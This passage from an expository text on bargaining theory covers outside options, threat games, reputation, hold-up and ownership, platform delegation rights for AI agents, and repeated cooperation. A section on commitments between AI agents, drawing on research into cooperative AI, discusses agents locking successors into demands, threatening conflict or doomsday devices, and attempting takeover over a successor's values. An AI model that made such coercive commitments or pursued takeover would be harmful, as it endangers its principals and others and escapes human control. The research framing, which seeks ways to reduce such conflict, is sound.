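Suppose instead that the buyer has an outside option worth 20 that he can take at any time. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) shows that the seller then charges the monopoly price in every period. The formulas for two possible values in *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option* (Hwang and Li, 2013) give a price of 80 in this example. A high-value buyer pays it and a low-value buyer leaves.

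The buyer's outside option raises the price from 60 to 80 because it removes his reason to wait. The seller will never charge less than 40, since even a low-value buyer would pay that much rather than leave. A low-value buyer can therefore get at most 20 by waiting, and he can get 20 now by leaving, so he leaves. Any buyer who stays must have a high value, so the seller has no reason to charge him less than 80. At that price a high-value buyer would also get at most 20 by waiting, so he buys or leaves at once. Since no buyer waits for a price cut, the seller can keep the price at 80.

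A high-value buyer thus gains 40 without an outside option and only 20 with one. The option hurts him, which cannot happen under the outside option principle, because low-value buyers leave and he can no longer benefit from the seller's belief that he might be one of them. The low-value buyer gains 20 from having the option. The seller's expected revenue falls from about 60 to 48, so in this example she would also prefer a buyer without the option.

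This result is sensitive to timing. In Hwang and Li's model, the option arrives at a random moment, and the seller can make many offers before it does. Coase's logic applies during that interval, however short it is on average. If the option arrives at a rate μ and the players discount at a rate r, the opening price approaches the low value minus μ/(μ + r) times the value of the option. With a low value of 60, an option worth 20 and μ nine times r, the price approaches 60 − 18 = 42. A buyer who will have the option almost at once may therefore pay close to 40, compared with 80 for a buyer who has it from the start. This low-price outcome is the only equilibrium outcome if the seller can see whether the option has arrived, and one of several if she cannot.

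Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, raises a different objection, that a buyer who could take his outside option before talks began would never start them, because the buyer with the least to gain could expect no more than that option and would get it later. Fanning lets the buyer make a counter-offer and adds a tiny chance that either side will never move from a fixed price. If the possible buyers and fixed prices vary widely enough, the seller can in effect make a final offer at any price up to the buyer's lowest possible option or half his lowest possible value, whichever is greater. This remains the main result in the version *Econometrica* published in 2026.

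In one of Fanning's examples, the buyer is known to value the item at 100, but his outside option is equally likely to be worth anything from nearly 0 to 100. The seller charges about 50, and every buyer whose option is worth more than 50 leaves, although nearly all of them would have gained from a deal at some lower price. If the seller knew that the option was worth 60, she would charge 40 and the buyer would stay, as the principle predicts. The principle therefore fails in this model because the seller doesn't know what the option is worth.

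Uncertainty about options can also cause delay. Chang (2016), in *Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options*, explains why a seller might want it. Suppose four buyers in five value an item at 100 and have an outside option worth 40, while the fifth values it at 50 and has an option worth 5. The seller cannot tell them apart. She could charge everyone 45, or charge 60 and sell only to the first group, for an average of 48 per buyer. Or she could charge 60 now and announce a later price of about 43, after a wait that reduces the value of any payoff by 30%. A buyer from the first group would get no more than 40 by waiting, so he buys now. The other buyer would get 5 by waiting, the same as by leaving, so he is willing to wait. The seller's average revenue rises to 54.

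This works only because the two kinds of buyer have different options. If both had the same one, any delayed price that kept the low-value buyer in the talks would also tempt the high-value buyer to wait. The seller must also have some way of sticking to her plan. Chang finds that without a binding commitment, such delays can still occur when the buyer's option arrives at a random time, but not when he has it from the start. Chang and Lee (2022) show in *Price skimming* that a seller who cannot commit can earn as much as one who can, but only if the buyer's option might be worth nothing.

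Delay can also convey information, and an outside option can interfere with this. In Wickelgren's (2009) *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a low-value buyer can reveal his value by responding slowly, since he loses less by waiting than a high-value buyer would. If the seller can break off talks and sell on the open market, the buyer may not be able to wait long enough to show that his value is low. A high-value buyer could then pass for a low-value one after only a short wait, so high-value buyers no longer all accept the seller's first offer, and the outside option leaves the seller worse off.

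### What the principle needs

The principle is most likely to hold when the other side can respond before the holder of the option leaves, the talks will not change the option's value, and both sides know roughly what that value is. An employee with a written offer from another firm, open until Friday, nearly meets these conditions. The employer can see the offer, has time to match it, and knows that the employee will lose it by waiting too long. Aruna is in a similar position if a second buyer has made a fixed offer for her house. If the second buyer has only asked to see the house, the principle also requires that she would readily turn to him and that he would fear losing the house if he refused her price.

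None of these failures makes split-the-difference the right prediction. In Abreu and Manea's example, the split-the-difference price is 80, but any price between 50 and 100 is possible.

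## Commitments and threats as fallbacks, including between AI agents

In most of the models above, circumstances fix each side's fallback. But a bargainer can sometimes choose its fallback by committing in advance to what it will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or doing damage.

If A leaves the joint project, B loses its share but keeps whatever it could earn alone. Harm, in this sense, pushes B below that level, as when A wrecks B's equipment and B ends up with less than if the two had never met. The distinction can be unclear when one side has come to depend on the other. A supplier who stops deliveries just before the harvest is only leaving, but the farmer may be worse off than if the supplier had never existed.

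A warning that one will leave is also easier to believe than a threat, because an agent with a good outside option gains by leaving. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* describes a threatened action as one that hurts the player making the threat as well as its target. The threat is therefore empty unless something binds that player to carry it out.

### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations involving threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restate his model as a two-stage game. Each player first independently chooses a threat, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains by the Nash bargaining solution.

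In the joint project, where money can change hands, that solution gives A

50 + (d1 − d2)/2,

where d1 and d2 are the disagreement payoffs of A and B. Only the difference between them matters. Without threats it is 30, and A gets 65 as before.

Suppose B can commit to sabotaging A's solo work if they fail to agree, and the sabotage would reduce A's payoff by 40 and B's by 10. The disagreement payoffs become −10 for each, so they split the 100 equally. B gains 15 from the threat, even though carrying it out would hurt B too. A can also make a threat, which if carried out would reduce B's payoff by 30 and A's by 20. The table gives A's share first and B's second.

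| | B makes no threat | B threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 65, 35 | 50, 50 |
| A threatens B | 70, 30 | 55, 45 |

Each player does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so they end up with 55 and 45. A threat benefits the player who makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. If carrying out A's threat would take 30 from B but 40 from A, A would lose 5 by making it.

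Nobody carries out a threat in this model, because the players always agree. The threats' only effect is to move 10 units from A to B. But if the talks did fail, A would get −30 and B −40, compared with 30 and 0 if they had parted without carrying out any threats.

The result depends on commitment. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the offers and counter-offers explicitly, with and without commitment to the threats. Their results differed from the standard ones and matched Nash's only under extra assumptions. They concluded that the standard analysis makes those assumptions tacitly.

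Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when players interact repeatedly than in Nash's original setting. In their 2007 model, two players affect each other's payoffs in every round until they sign a binding contract, and either may, with small probability, be a type who follows a fixed strategy regardless of self-interest. As that probability approaches zero, a rational player can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff in every round and meanwhile carrying out the action that Nash's theory recommends as a threat. The harm therefore occurs during the disagreement, so it affects the players' inside options.

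### Bargainers who may never give in

A player can also commit to a demand. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, start from Rubinstein's model and add a chance that each player is obstinate. An obstinate player always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A rational player can pretend to be obstinate.

Suppose A and B are both rational, but each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is an obstinate type who demands 60 of the 100. Both discount the future at 1% a day, and they can make offers very often. The argument then goes as follows:

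1. Each demands 60, since asking for anything else would reveal that it is rational.
2. If A alone reveals itself, B has every reason to keep up the pretence and A expects a long wait, so A gives in at once. Revealing oneself therefore amounts to accepting 40.
3. Each would rather the other gave in first. Waiting a day costs A about 0.4, which is 1% of the 40 it could have now. If B gives in, A gains an extra 20. A is willing to wait only if B gives in with a probability of about 2% a day, and the same is true of B.
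4. The longer a player holds out, the likelier it is to be obstinate. After about 230 days without a concession, each is certain that the other will never give in, and concessions stop.

About half of these disputes last more than 17 days. A rational player expects a payoff of only 40, the same as if it had conceded at the start, while an immediate equal split would have given it 50.

Demanding more weakens a bargainer here. If A's obstinate type demanded 70 instead, a rational A pretending to be that type would have to concede immediately with 68% probability. B loses less by waiting when A offers it only 30, so A needs to concede only half as fast as before to keep B waiting, and A's reputation for obstinacy grows more slowly than B's. A's reputation can catch up only if A usually concedes at the outset, which makes holding out stronger evidence of obstinacy. If the chance of obstinacy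 were one in a million, A would concede immediately 97% of the time.

This is why delay disappears in Abreu and Gul's model as obstinate types become rare, provided that players have enough kinds of them to imitate. Players then avoid greedy demands, and their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. Equally patient players get half each, as in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers.

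That prediction depends on obstinate types whose demands are fixed from the start. Sanktjohanser (2025) lets obstinate types choose their initial demands and finds that, when these types are rare, any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that subjects did mimic the obstinate types, which is some evidence for the incentive to imitate.

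### How an outside option defeats a pose

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that outside options can cancel the effect of obstinacy. If A and B each have an outside option worth 45 and the obstinate demand is still 60, B would rather leave than accept the 40 that an obstinate A would allow it. If A pretends to be obstinate and B believes it, B leaves, and A gets 45 instead of 60. A also can't use its reputation to win something in between, such as 54, because an obstinate player would never ask for 54. Pretending can bring either player only delay or a breakup, so both reveal that they aren't obstinate as soon as possible.

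Compte and Jehiel prove that this is the only equilibrium when leaving beats accepting the inflexible demand. They reach a similar conclusion when outside options may become available only later, or when only one party has one. Heggedal and co-authors tested the idea in the laboratory, with robots as the obstinate players.

An outside option worth 45 is not binding, so under the outside option principle it should make no difference. Here, however, it removes the other side's reason to pretend to be committed, which spares both players a costly contest and lets them settle near 50–50. An outside option that nobody uses can therefore matter without guaranteeing anyone a minimum share.

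The protection works only against sufficiently greedy demands. An obstinate player who demanded 52 would leave the other 48, which is better than 45, so a rational player could profitably imitate that type. Fanning points out that Compte and Jehiel do not consider such generous types. His own model includes them, and in it rational bargainers do imitate them.

### Commitments between AI agents

People find it hard to prove that they will never back down. AI agents might find it easier, for example by handing a negotiation to a successor whose instructions the other side can inspect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, studies what could go wrong when AI agents make such commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center's general model, in which two agents bargain over a contested resource such as computing power or the values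 of a jointly trained successor.

Each agent reports its demand and its policy if bargaining fails, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. DiGiovanni calls both outside options, so the term here covers harming as well as leaving. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If they commit to incompatible demands, each carries out its policy.

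A program is a procedure that determines both an agent's demand and its policy, and it can depend on the other agent's program. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually accept this. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Before bargaining starts, the agents may bind themselves to parts of a program, look for information about each other's commitments, or develop new ways to commit.

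The structure resembles Nash's threat game, but agreement is not guaranteed. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simple case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has too.

An agent could instead promise to drop its demand if it clashed with the other's. But the other agent could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer an unconditional commitment. An agent may also refuse information, to show that the other has nothing to gain by committing first. If both refuse, their demands are more likely to clash. In the joint project, if their demands clashed after both had committed to their threats, A would end up with −30 and B with −40.

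### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

Agents may fail to agree on a fair split because they disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each of two players may dare or swerve. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will see a coin flip to decide who dares and who swerves as an improvement. Asking the players what they expect does not help, since both have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

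A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For instance, two countries on the brink of war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. They would avoid the war without either giving up bargaining strength.

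Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such improvements with what they call token games. The players choose symbols that have no effect in themselves, having bound themselves beforehand to act in the real game according to the symbols chosen. In one version of Chicken, the payoffs change as follows:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
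| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players can achieve this improvement because one of them has a further action, conceding, that it would never choose by itself but that gives the other player 8. When both choose the symbol for daring, they hold a lottery in which they really collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

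The incentives stay the same because, in either game, a player does better by daring if it thinks the other will dare with a probability below one in six. Both should therefore play as they would have in the original game, and each can expect to gain without agreeing on who would have won. This assumes that people or agents play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or trade with an outside party on the result. In randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments between players, made improvements substantially more common and larger.

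A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose A trains its AI agent to mind the deletion of a worthless file exactly as much as the sabotage of A's work. If deleting the file is also easier for B, B will threaten that instead. The agent gives in as often as before, but when it doesn't, A loses only the file. As *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains, B has to trust that the agent cares about both equally. Unlike a commitment never to yield to threats, a surrogate goal does not make B worse off.

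### Renegotiation programs

These schemes still work only if each agent wants to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this with programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy as its default. If both sides use renegotiation programs and their defaults would clash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both sides. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they carry out their defaults.

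In the paper's example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, no meeting happens and both principals get nothing. With renegotiation programs, each assistant could still insist on its favourite first, and the programs could move them to the third slot if they clash.

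Agents may still disagree about which improvement to take. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and a fixed rule then picks one that both accept. Under their assumptions, every agent gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 in the scheduling example and zero, the payoff from conceding everything, in a dispute over 100 that the parties can split in any way.

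So the guarantee removes the destruction but may not produce a deal. In an example from the Center's agenda, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the one demanding 80% will trigger a doomsday device if they fail to agree. After renegotiating, each side might still attempt a takeover, but without the device.

The 2024 result assumes that the agents submit binding programs simultaneously, can read each other's code precisely and know each other's payoffs. Each must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The work from 2026 relaxes or questions many of these assumptions. DiGiovanni's general model still assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, but the agents need not commit at the same time, read each other's code or hold accurate beliefs about each other.

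The agenda discusses possible failures more openly. An agent that expects renegotiation to soften any conflict may demand more at the start, and others may then refuse to take part. The 2024 programs may also give an aggressive opponent too good a fallback. The agenda suggests making that fallback conditional but does not yet confirm that this works formally. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. A developer who forbids an AI to change its values, for good safety reasons, could accidentally rule out surrogate goals.

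### What a guaranteed peaceful exit would change

Suppose instead that either agent could leave the joint project unharmed and keep what it can earn alone. In Nash's threat game, this would fix the disagreement payoffs at 30 for A and zero for B. A's share would rise from 55 to 65 and B's would fall by 10, so B might well oppose this right to leave unharmed, even though it would also protect B from A's threat.

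Incompatible demands would also do less harm. A would get 30 instead of −30, and B would get nothing instead of −40. For A, this is better than the guarantee from renegotiation programs, which might leave it with zero. But the agents would still lose the surplus of 70 whenever they parted.

The two sides might also part more often. Suppose A can accept 40 now or hold out for 60. If failure leaves A with −30, holding out is better only when the probability that B will yield is above 78%. If A can instead leave peacefully with 30, the probability need only exceed 33%. An exit right therefore lowers the threshold, while a token game leaves it unchanged. Whether the right reduces the expected loss depends on how much more stubborn it makes both sides.

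A peaceful exit also would not stop an agent from committing to a demand. If A can bind itself to leave unless its demand is met, its threat is credible, and B does better to accept even 10 than to get nothing. In Compte and Jehiel's argument, the exit protects A from B pretending to be similarly committed only when B offers A less than the exit is worth. An exit worth 30 protects A against a demand for 75 but not against a demand for 60.

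A can earn something by itself, but when two AIs dispute a fixed stock of computing power, one that leaves peacefully without any of it gets nothing. If an AI has a right to leave with half, that right already settles much of the dispute.

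## What a leaver keeps: assets, investment and hold-up

The value of an agent's outside option depends partly on what it may take when it leaves. Suppose A could earn 60 alone with the equipment it brought to the joint project, but only 30 without it. Having to leave the equipment behind would then impose an exit cost of 30, which lowers A's share from 80 to 65 under split-the-difference and from 60 to 50 under the outside option principle. A's share falls even though the two reach a deal and A never gives up the equipment.

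These figures assume that the equipment is useless to B. If B could earn 30 alone with it, the two would have equal fallbacks and split the 100 evenly under either rule. If the equipment were worth the full 60 to whoever held it and A could earn nothing without it, A would get 20 under split-the-difference and 40 under the outside option principle.

Forfeiture may discourage partners from leaving, but it also affects whether they bring anything valuable to the project in the first place.

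### Hold-up

Suppose the project earns 100 only if A first spends 55 on software that is useless without B. The project is worth doing, since it earns 45 more than it costs. But once A has spent the money, the two bargain over the whole 100. If neither has a fallback, A gets 50 and ends up 5 worse off than if it had never started. If A foresees this, it will not write the software. Economists call this hold-up, where one party takes the value of another's investment by renegotiating after the cost is sunk.

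The obvious remedy is a contract in which B agrees beforehand to bear part of the cost. That works if a court can check what A did and the contract covers whatever happens later. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the gaps that contracts often leave. A publisher might order a fixed number of copies from a printer and then find that another print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it, so a printer who owns the press can charge more. Grossman and Hart call such powers residual rights of control and define ownership as having them.

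In another of their examples, a power station next to a coal mine has a boiler that works badly with impure coal. Nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If the problem turns out to be ash, a station that owns the mine can order the miners to dig elsewhere, while a mine that owns the station can order changes to the boiler. Grossman and Hart assume the two managers will negotiate an efficient solution either way, but ownership determines what happens if they don't, and therefore who has to pay whom.

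Grossman and Hart also assume that the managers split the gains from this negotiation equally. When deciding how much to invest, each manager therefore gives half the weight to what would happen without an agreement, although that outcome never occurs. If the station buys the mine, the station's manager has more reason to invest, but the mine's manager has less. They conclude that one firm should buy another only when the gain outweighs the loss.

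### Who should own the yacht

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their main example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon would value at 240. The skill is useful only to this tycoon and only on one yacht. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which isn't enough for him to learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and gets 120, which is enough. The chef would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

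Suppose that the skipper can add another 240 by spending 100 on studying the local islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper needs two people's consent and would get only 80, so he won't invest. If the tycoon owns it, both the chef and the skipper invest. The tycoon should therefore be the owner even though he invests nothing, because neither of the others can profit without him anyway.

These divisions follow the Shapley value, which gives each party what it would add to the group by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. With two parties, it is the same as split-the-difference.

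In Hart and Moore's general model, people invest too little under any ownership arrangement, because each investor shares part of the return. If only one person has an investment to make, that person should own all the assets. Assets that are useless apart should have a single owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, either could block use of the yacht, so the tycoon would have to reach an agreement with both.

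Hart and Moore also advise against giving two people a veto over the same asset, though they note that the advice may be wrong when people invest in the asset itself rather than in their own skills. In *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, Blonski and Herbold work out when joint ownership gives partners the best incentives to cooperate.

### When ownership weakens the incentive to invest

Hart and Moore's advice relies on a bargaining rule under which fallbacks affect the split even when nobody uses them. To see how much the advice depends on this rule, let V be what A and B earn together, W what A could earn alone, and Z what B could earn alone. A small extra investment by A raises V by V′ and W by W′. Assume for now that it leaves Z unchanged, and that V′ is larger than W′, so the investment is worth more inside the project than outside.

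Under split-the-difference, A gets

W + (V − W − Z)/2 = (V + W − Z)/2,

so its return on the investment is V′/2 + W′/2. If A would have to leave without the assets that make its investment useful, W′ is smaller and A has less reason to invest. Ownership therefore motivates A.

Under the outside option principle, the return depends on whose option binds:

- If neither option binds, A gets V/2 and its return is V′/2.
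- If A's option binds, A gets W and its return is W′.
- If B's option binds, B gets Z, A gets V − Z, and A's return is V′.

A has the best incentive to invest when B's outside option binds, because B's payoff is then fixed and A keeps everything its investment adds. When A's outside option binds, A gets only what the investment would be worth elsewhere.

Suppose again that the equipment lets its owner earn 60 alone, while the other party could earn nothing alone. A can spend 12 to raise the project's value from 100 to 116, which is worth doing. If A owns the equipment, the spending also raises what A could earn alone from 60 to 70. In the last row of the table, A and B divide the equipment so that each could earn 30 alone before the investment.

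| Bargaining rule | Owner of the equipment | A's share before and after investing | A's gain before the cost of 12 | Does A invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference | A | 80, 93 | 13 | Yes |
| Split-the-difference | B | 20, 28 | 8 | No |
| Outside option principle | A | 60, 70 | 10 | No |
| Outside option principle | B | 40, 56 | 16 | Yes |
| Outside option principle | Divided | 50, 58 | 8 | No |

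The two rules have opposite implications for who should own the equipment. Under the outside option principle, A should sell it to B before investing, because the sale makes the investment possible and leaves them 4 better off in total. A would accept any price above 16, and B would pay up to 20.

De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, found this reversal when they replaced Hart and Moore's bargaining rule with alternating offers. If taking another job ends the talks, a manager with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets he works with. They also found that assets that are useless apart should sometimes have different owners. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, likewise found that losing an asset may increase the loser's incentive to invest, and attributed the disagreement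 with the earlier theory to the treatment of outside options.

It would be odd if ownership usually discouraged investment, as de Meza and Lockwood also thought. In *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999), they point out that part of an investment often stays with the asset when the investor leaves. Suppose a skipper can spend 16 on studying charts and improving a yacht's keel, which raises the revenue from a cruise with a chef from 80 to 100. If the chef owns the yacht, she could earn 50 without the skipper, or 60 once the keel is improved. Her outside option binds either way, so the skipper's share rises only from 30 to 40. He doesn't invest, because the gain of 10 is less than the 16 he would spend.

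If the skipper owns the yacht, the same work raises what he could earn without the chef from 50 to 70. His option binds, he gains 20, and he invests. Ownership motivates him, even under the outside option principle, because part of his work would strengthen the chef's position against him if she owned the yacht. If all his work consisted of studying charts, the chef would gain nothing from it after a split. He would then have a stronger incentive to invest if she owned the yacht.

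So ownership is most likely to encourage investment when the investment improves the asset itself, such as a machine or a database. It is more likely to discourage investment when the investor gains only personal knowledge or skill and leaving would end the talks. De Meza and Lockwood's 1998 article confirms the original theory for managers who can do other work while they negotiate, such as a yacht owner who can take paying passengers during a dispute. That work is an inside option, which affects the bargain even when nobody leaves.

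Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, later gave a different reason why ownership matters. Two parties can fix a price in advance, and this works well in normal times. But if the value or cost turns out to be exceptional, one party will hold up the other, and both may then cooperate less willingly. Hart argues that the right allocation of assets reduces the temptation to hold up the other party. His argument relies on uncertainty about payoffs, not on investments that a contract cannot cover.

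### Paying for a better outside option

A may also spend money on its outside option without improving the project, in which case V′ is zero but W′ is not. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a publisher that keeps a standby press to strengthen its position against its printer.

Under split-the-difference, A would pay up to 15 for an option worth 30 that it never means to use, and up to 30 for one worth 60. Under the outside option principle, it would pay nothing for the first and at most 10 for the second. If the outside option principle is right, bargainers have much less reason to waste money on such options.

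A party may still invest in an outside option to get a better deal if the other side makes the only offer. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, consider a buyer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a gain of 100. A selfish buyer offers practically nothing to a seller without an outside option. If the seller has paid 10 for an outside option worth 65, the buyer has to offer 65. The seller is then 55 better off and the buyer 65 worse off, so together they lose the 10. Morita and Servátka tested this in the laboratory because a buyer who resents the tactic may become less generous.

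Ownership can make such tactics more attractive. Morita and Servátka cite research on American trucking by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, who argue that a driver who owns his truck may search for other loads just to get better terms from his dispatcher. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) mention discouraging this kind of behaviour as one reason it can be best to take assets away from someone. But a fallback may also have a real use, as a standby press does when the printer's press might break down.

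Bargaining can also distort the kind of investment A makes. Suppose A can write specialised software that adds 16 to the project but is useless elsewhere. For the same cost, it could write more general software that adds 12 to the project and 10 to what A could earn alone. Under split-the-difference, A gains 8 from the specialised software and 11 from the general software, so it writes the general software, which is worse for the project. Under the outside option principle, if neither party's outside option binds, the gains are 8 and 6, so A writes the specialised software.

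### AI agents inside other companies' platforms

An AI agent that shops or answers messages for a user often has to work inside an account on someone else's platform. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether it may do so. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have an automated agent do what she may already do in her account, for as long as she authorises it. This differs from data portability, which lets her take her data elsewhere, because a platform could allow her to export everything and still ban her agent.

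In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain. The user sets up workflows and specifies her preferences, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform maintains its security and infrastructure. If the platform can refuse agents at will, the user and the provider get nothing from their joint work without its consent, like a partner who forfeits everything on leaving. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the two can still obtain some value, C, without the platform's cooperation.

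Zhang and Xu use the Shapley value to split the total. Compared with a platform veto, the protected right gives the user and the provider C/6 more each and the platform C/3 less. If C is 24, the user and the provider each gain 4 and the platform loses 8. C grows with what the user and the provider invest, so under the protected right each gets an extra sixth of whatever its own investment adds to C. A veto removes this extra return, and Zhang and Xu conclude that both will invest less.

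But this conclusion depends on a bargaining rule under which a fallback affects the split even if nobody uses it. In Zhang and Xu's baseline example, C is about a quarter of what the three can produce together. If the user and the provider bargained with the platform as a single party under the outside option principle, they would get half without any protected right, so a fallback worth a quarter would change neither their share nor their investment. The fallback would matter if the agent could keep working in the account during a dispute, because C would then be an inside option. A right to delegate may therefore do little for investment if the platform can suspend the agent until the two sides agree.

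An unconditional right also has drawbacks. An agent may leak private data, overload the platform or make fraud harder to detect, and its provider bears only part of the harm. The risks vary by platform, since a shopping agent mostly affects its user and the shop, while an agent in a messaging account also handles what other people have written. Zhang and Xu use the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as a model of the shopping case and the one between WeChat and Doubao as a model of the messaging case, without judging the merits of either.

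They propose certifying agents. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it could exclude any agent that did not meet the standard. To qualify, an agent would have to get the user's explicit, revocable permission, keep reliable logs, respect limits on how often it contacts the platform, and use no more data than its task requires.

This assumes a certifier can measure risk reasonably well. Zhang and Xu accept that mistakes would admit some unsafe agents and exclude some safe ones, so they call for monitoring and appeals. The certifier must also be impartial. Platforms know their own systems best, but they could use safety as a pretext for excluding rivals. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer independent auditors under public oversight when a platform competes with agent providers.

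Providers must also find certification worth its cost. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, the best standard requires more investment than a provider would make even in return for protected access. They suggest subsidies or reduced liability to close the gap.

In the simulation, the provider invests 1.01 under a platform veto, 1.08 under an unconditional right and 1.96 under certification, so most of the increase comes from the standard's minimum requirement rather than the provider's stronger bargaining position. Zhang and Xu report that the welfare loss falls from 19.5% of the best possible outcome under a veto to 9.5% under certification. They chose the parameters for illustration, and the reported results do not fit their formulas. The investments listed for the best possible outcome should produce an output of about 16.8, but they report 12.39.

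The model also favours certification by using one number for both an agent's capability and its safety, so a provider that invests to meet the safety standard automatically makes its agent more productive. If audit logs and access controls cost money without helping the agent do its job, certification would bring a smaller gain, and a strict standard might divert money from making the agent more useful.

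## Whether a right to leave sustains or weakens repeated cooperation

Most of the bargaining models above end once the parties agree. In a lasting arrangement, each party also has to keep its side of the deal in every round, often with no court to enforce it. A party will cooperate only if it would lose more later by cheating than it would gain now. A right to leave affects both how much a cheating party stands to lose and how the wronged party can respond.

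### How much patience cooperation needs

Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

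Repetition can change this. Suppose A and B play without a known last round, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. With a discount factor of d, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) to each. A cheat gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the cheat has to stay and take its punishment. If it can leave and earn w per round elsewhere, w replaces the 1, and the condition becomes

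d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − w).

A player that could cheat and then earn 2 elsewhere will cooperate only if its discount factor is at least 0.67. If its partner can expel it and leave it with nothing, 0.4 is enough. Two players with discount factors of 0.6 would cooperate if neither could leave, but not if either could leave for 2. If the outside payoff w is 3 or more, a player will not cooperate however patient it is.

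Under the outside option principle, an option worth 2 would not affect how the players divide the gains, because neither would leave for 2 while getting 3 from cooperating. The option can still destroy their cooperation, because a player who cheats can leave for 2 instead of staying to be punished with a payoff of 1.

An exit cost can restore cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.6, cheating and then leaving for an outside option worth 2 a round yields 8 in total, compared with 7.5 for cooperating. A one-time exit cost of 0.84, charged to the cheater in the next round, brings the value of cheating just below 7.5.

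Cooperation also weakens when partners may leave for reasons unrelated to cheating. If there is a one in five chance each round that B will move away, A has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. If A would get 1 a round after B leaves, A needs a discount factor of 0.625 instead of 0.5 to keep cooperating. Lower barriers to exit may also lead people to focus more narrowly on their own interest, as Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) concluded from an experiment.

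### What leaving does for the wronged party

The same right lets a player escape from a cheat, which makes it less risky to cooperate with someone untested. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and can earn 2 a round alone, which is worth 20 in total. Joining a cooperative partner would bring A 30. A habitual cheat would give A nothing in the first round. If A then had to stay and defect, it would get 1 a round, for a total of 9, but if it could go back to working alone after the first round, its total would be 18. A would therefore join if the chance of meeting a cheat was below 83% with a right to leave, or below 48% without one.

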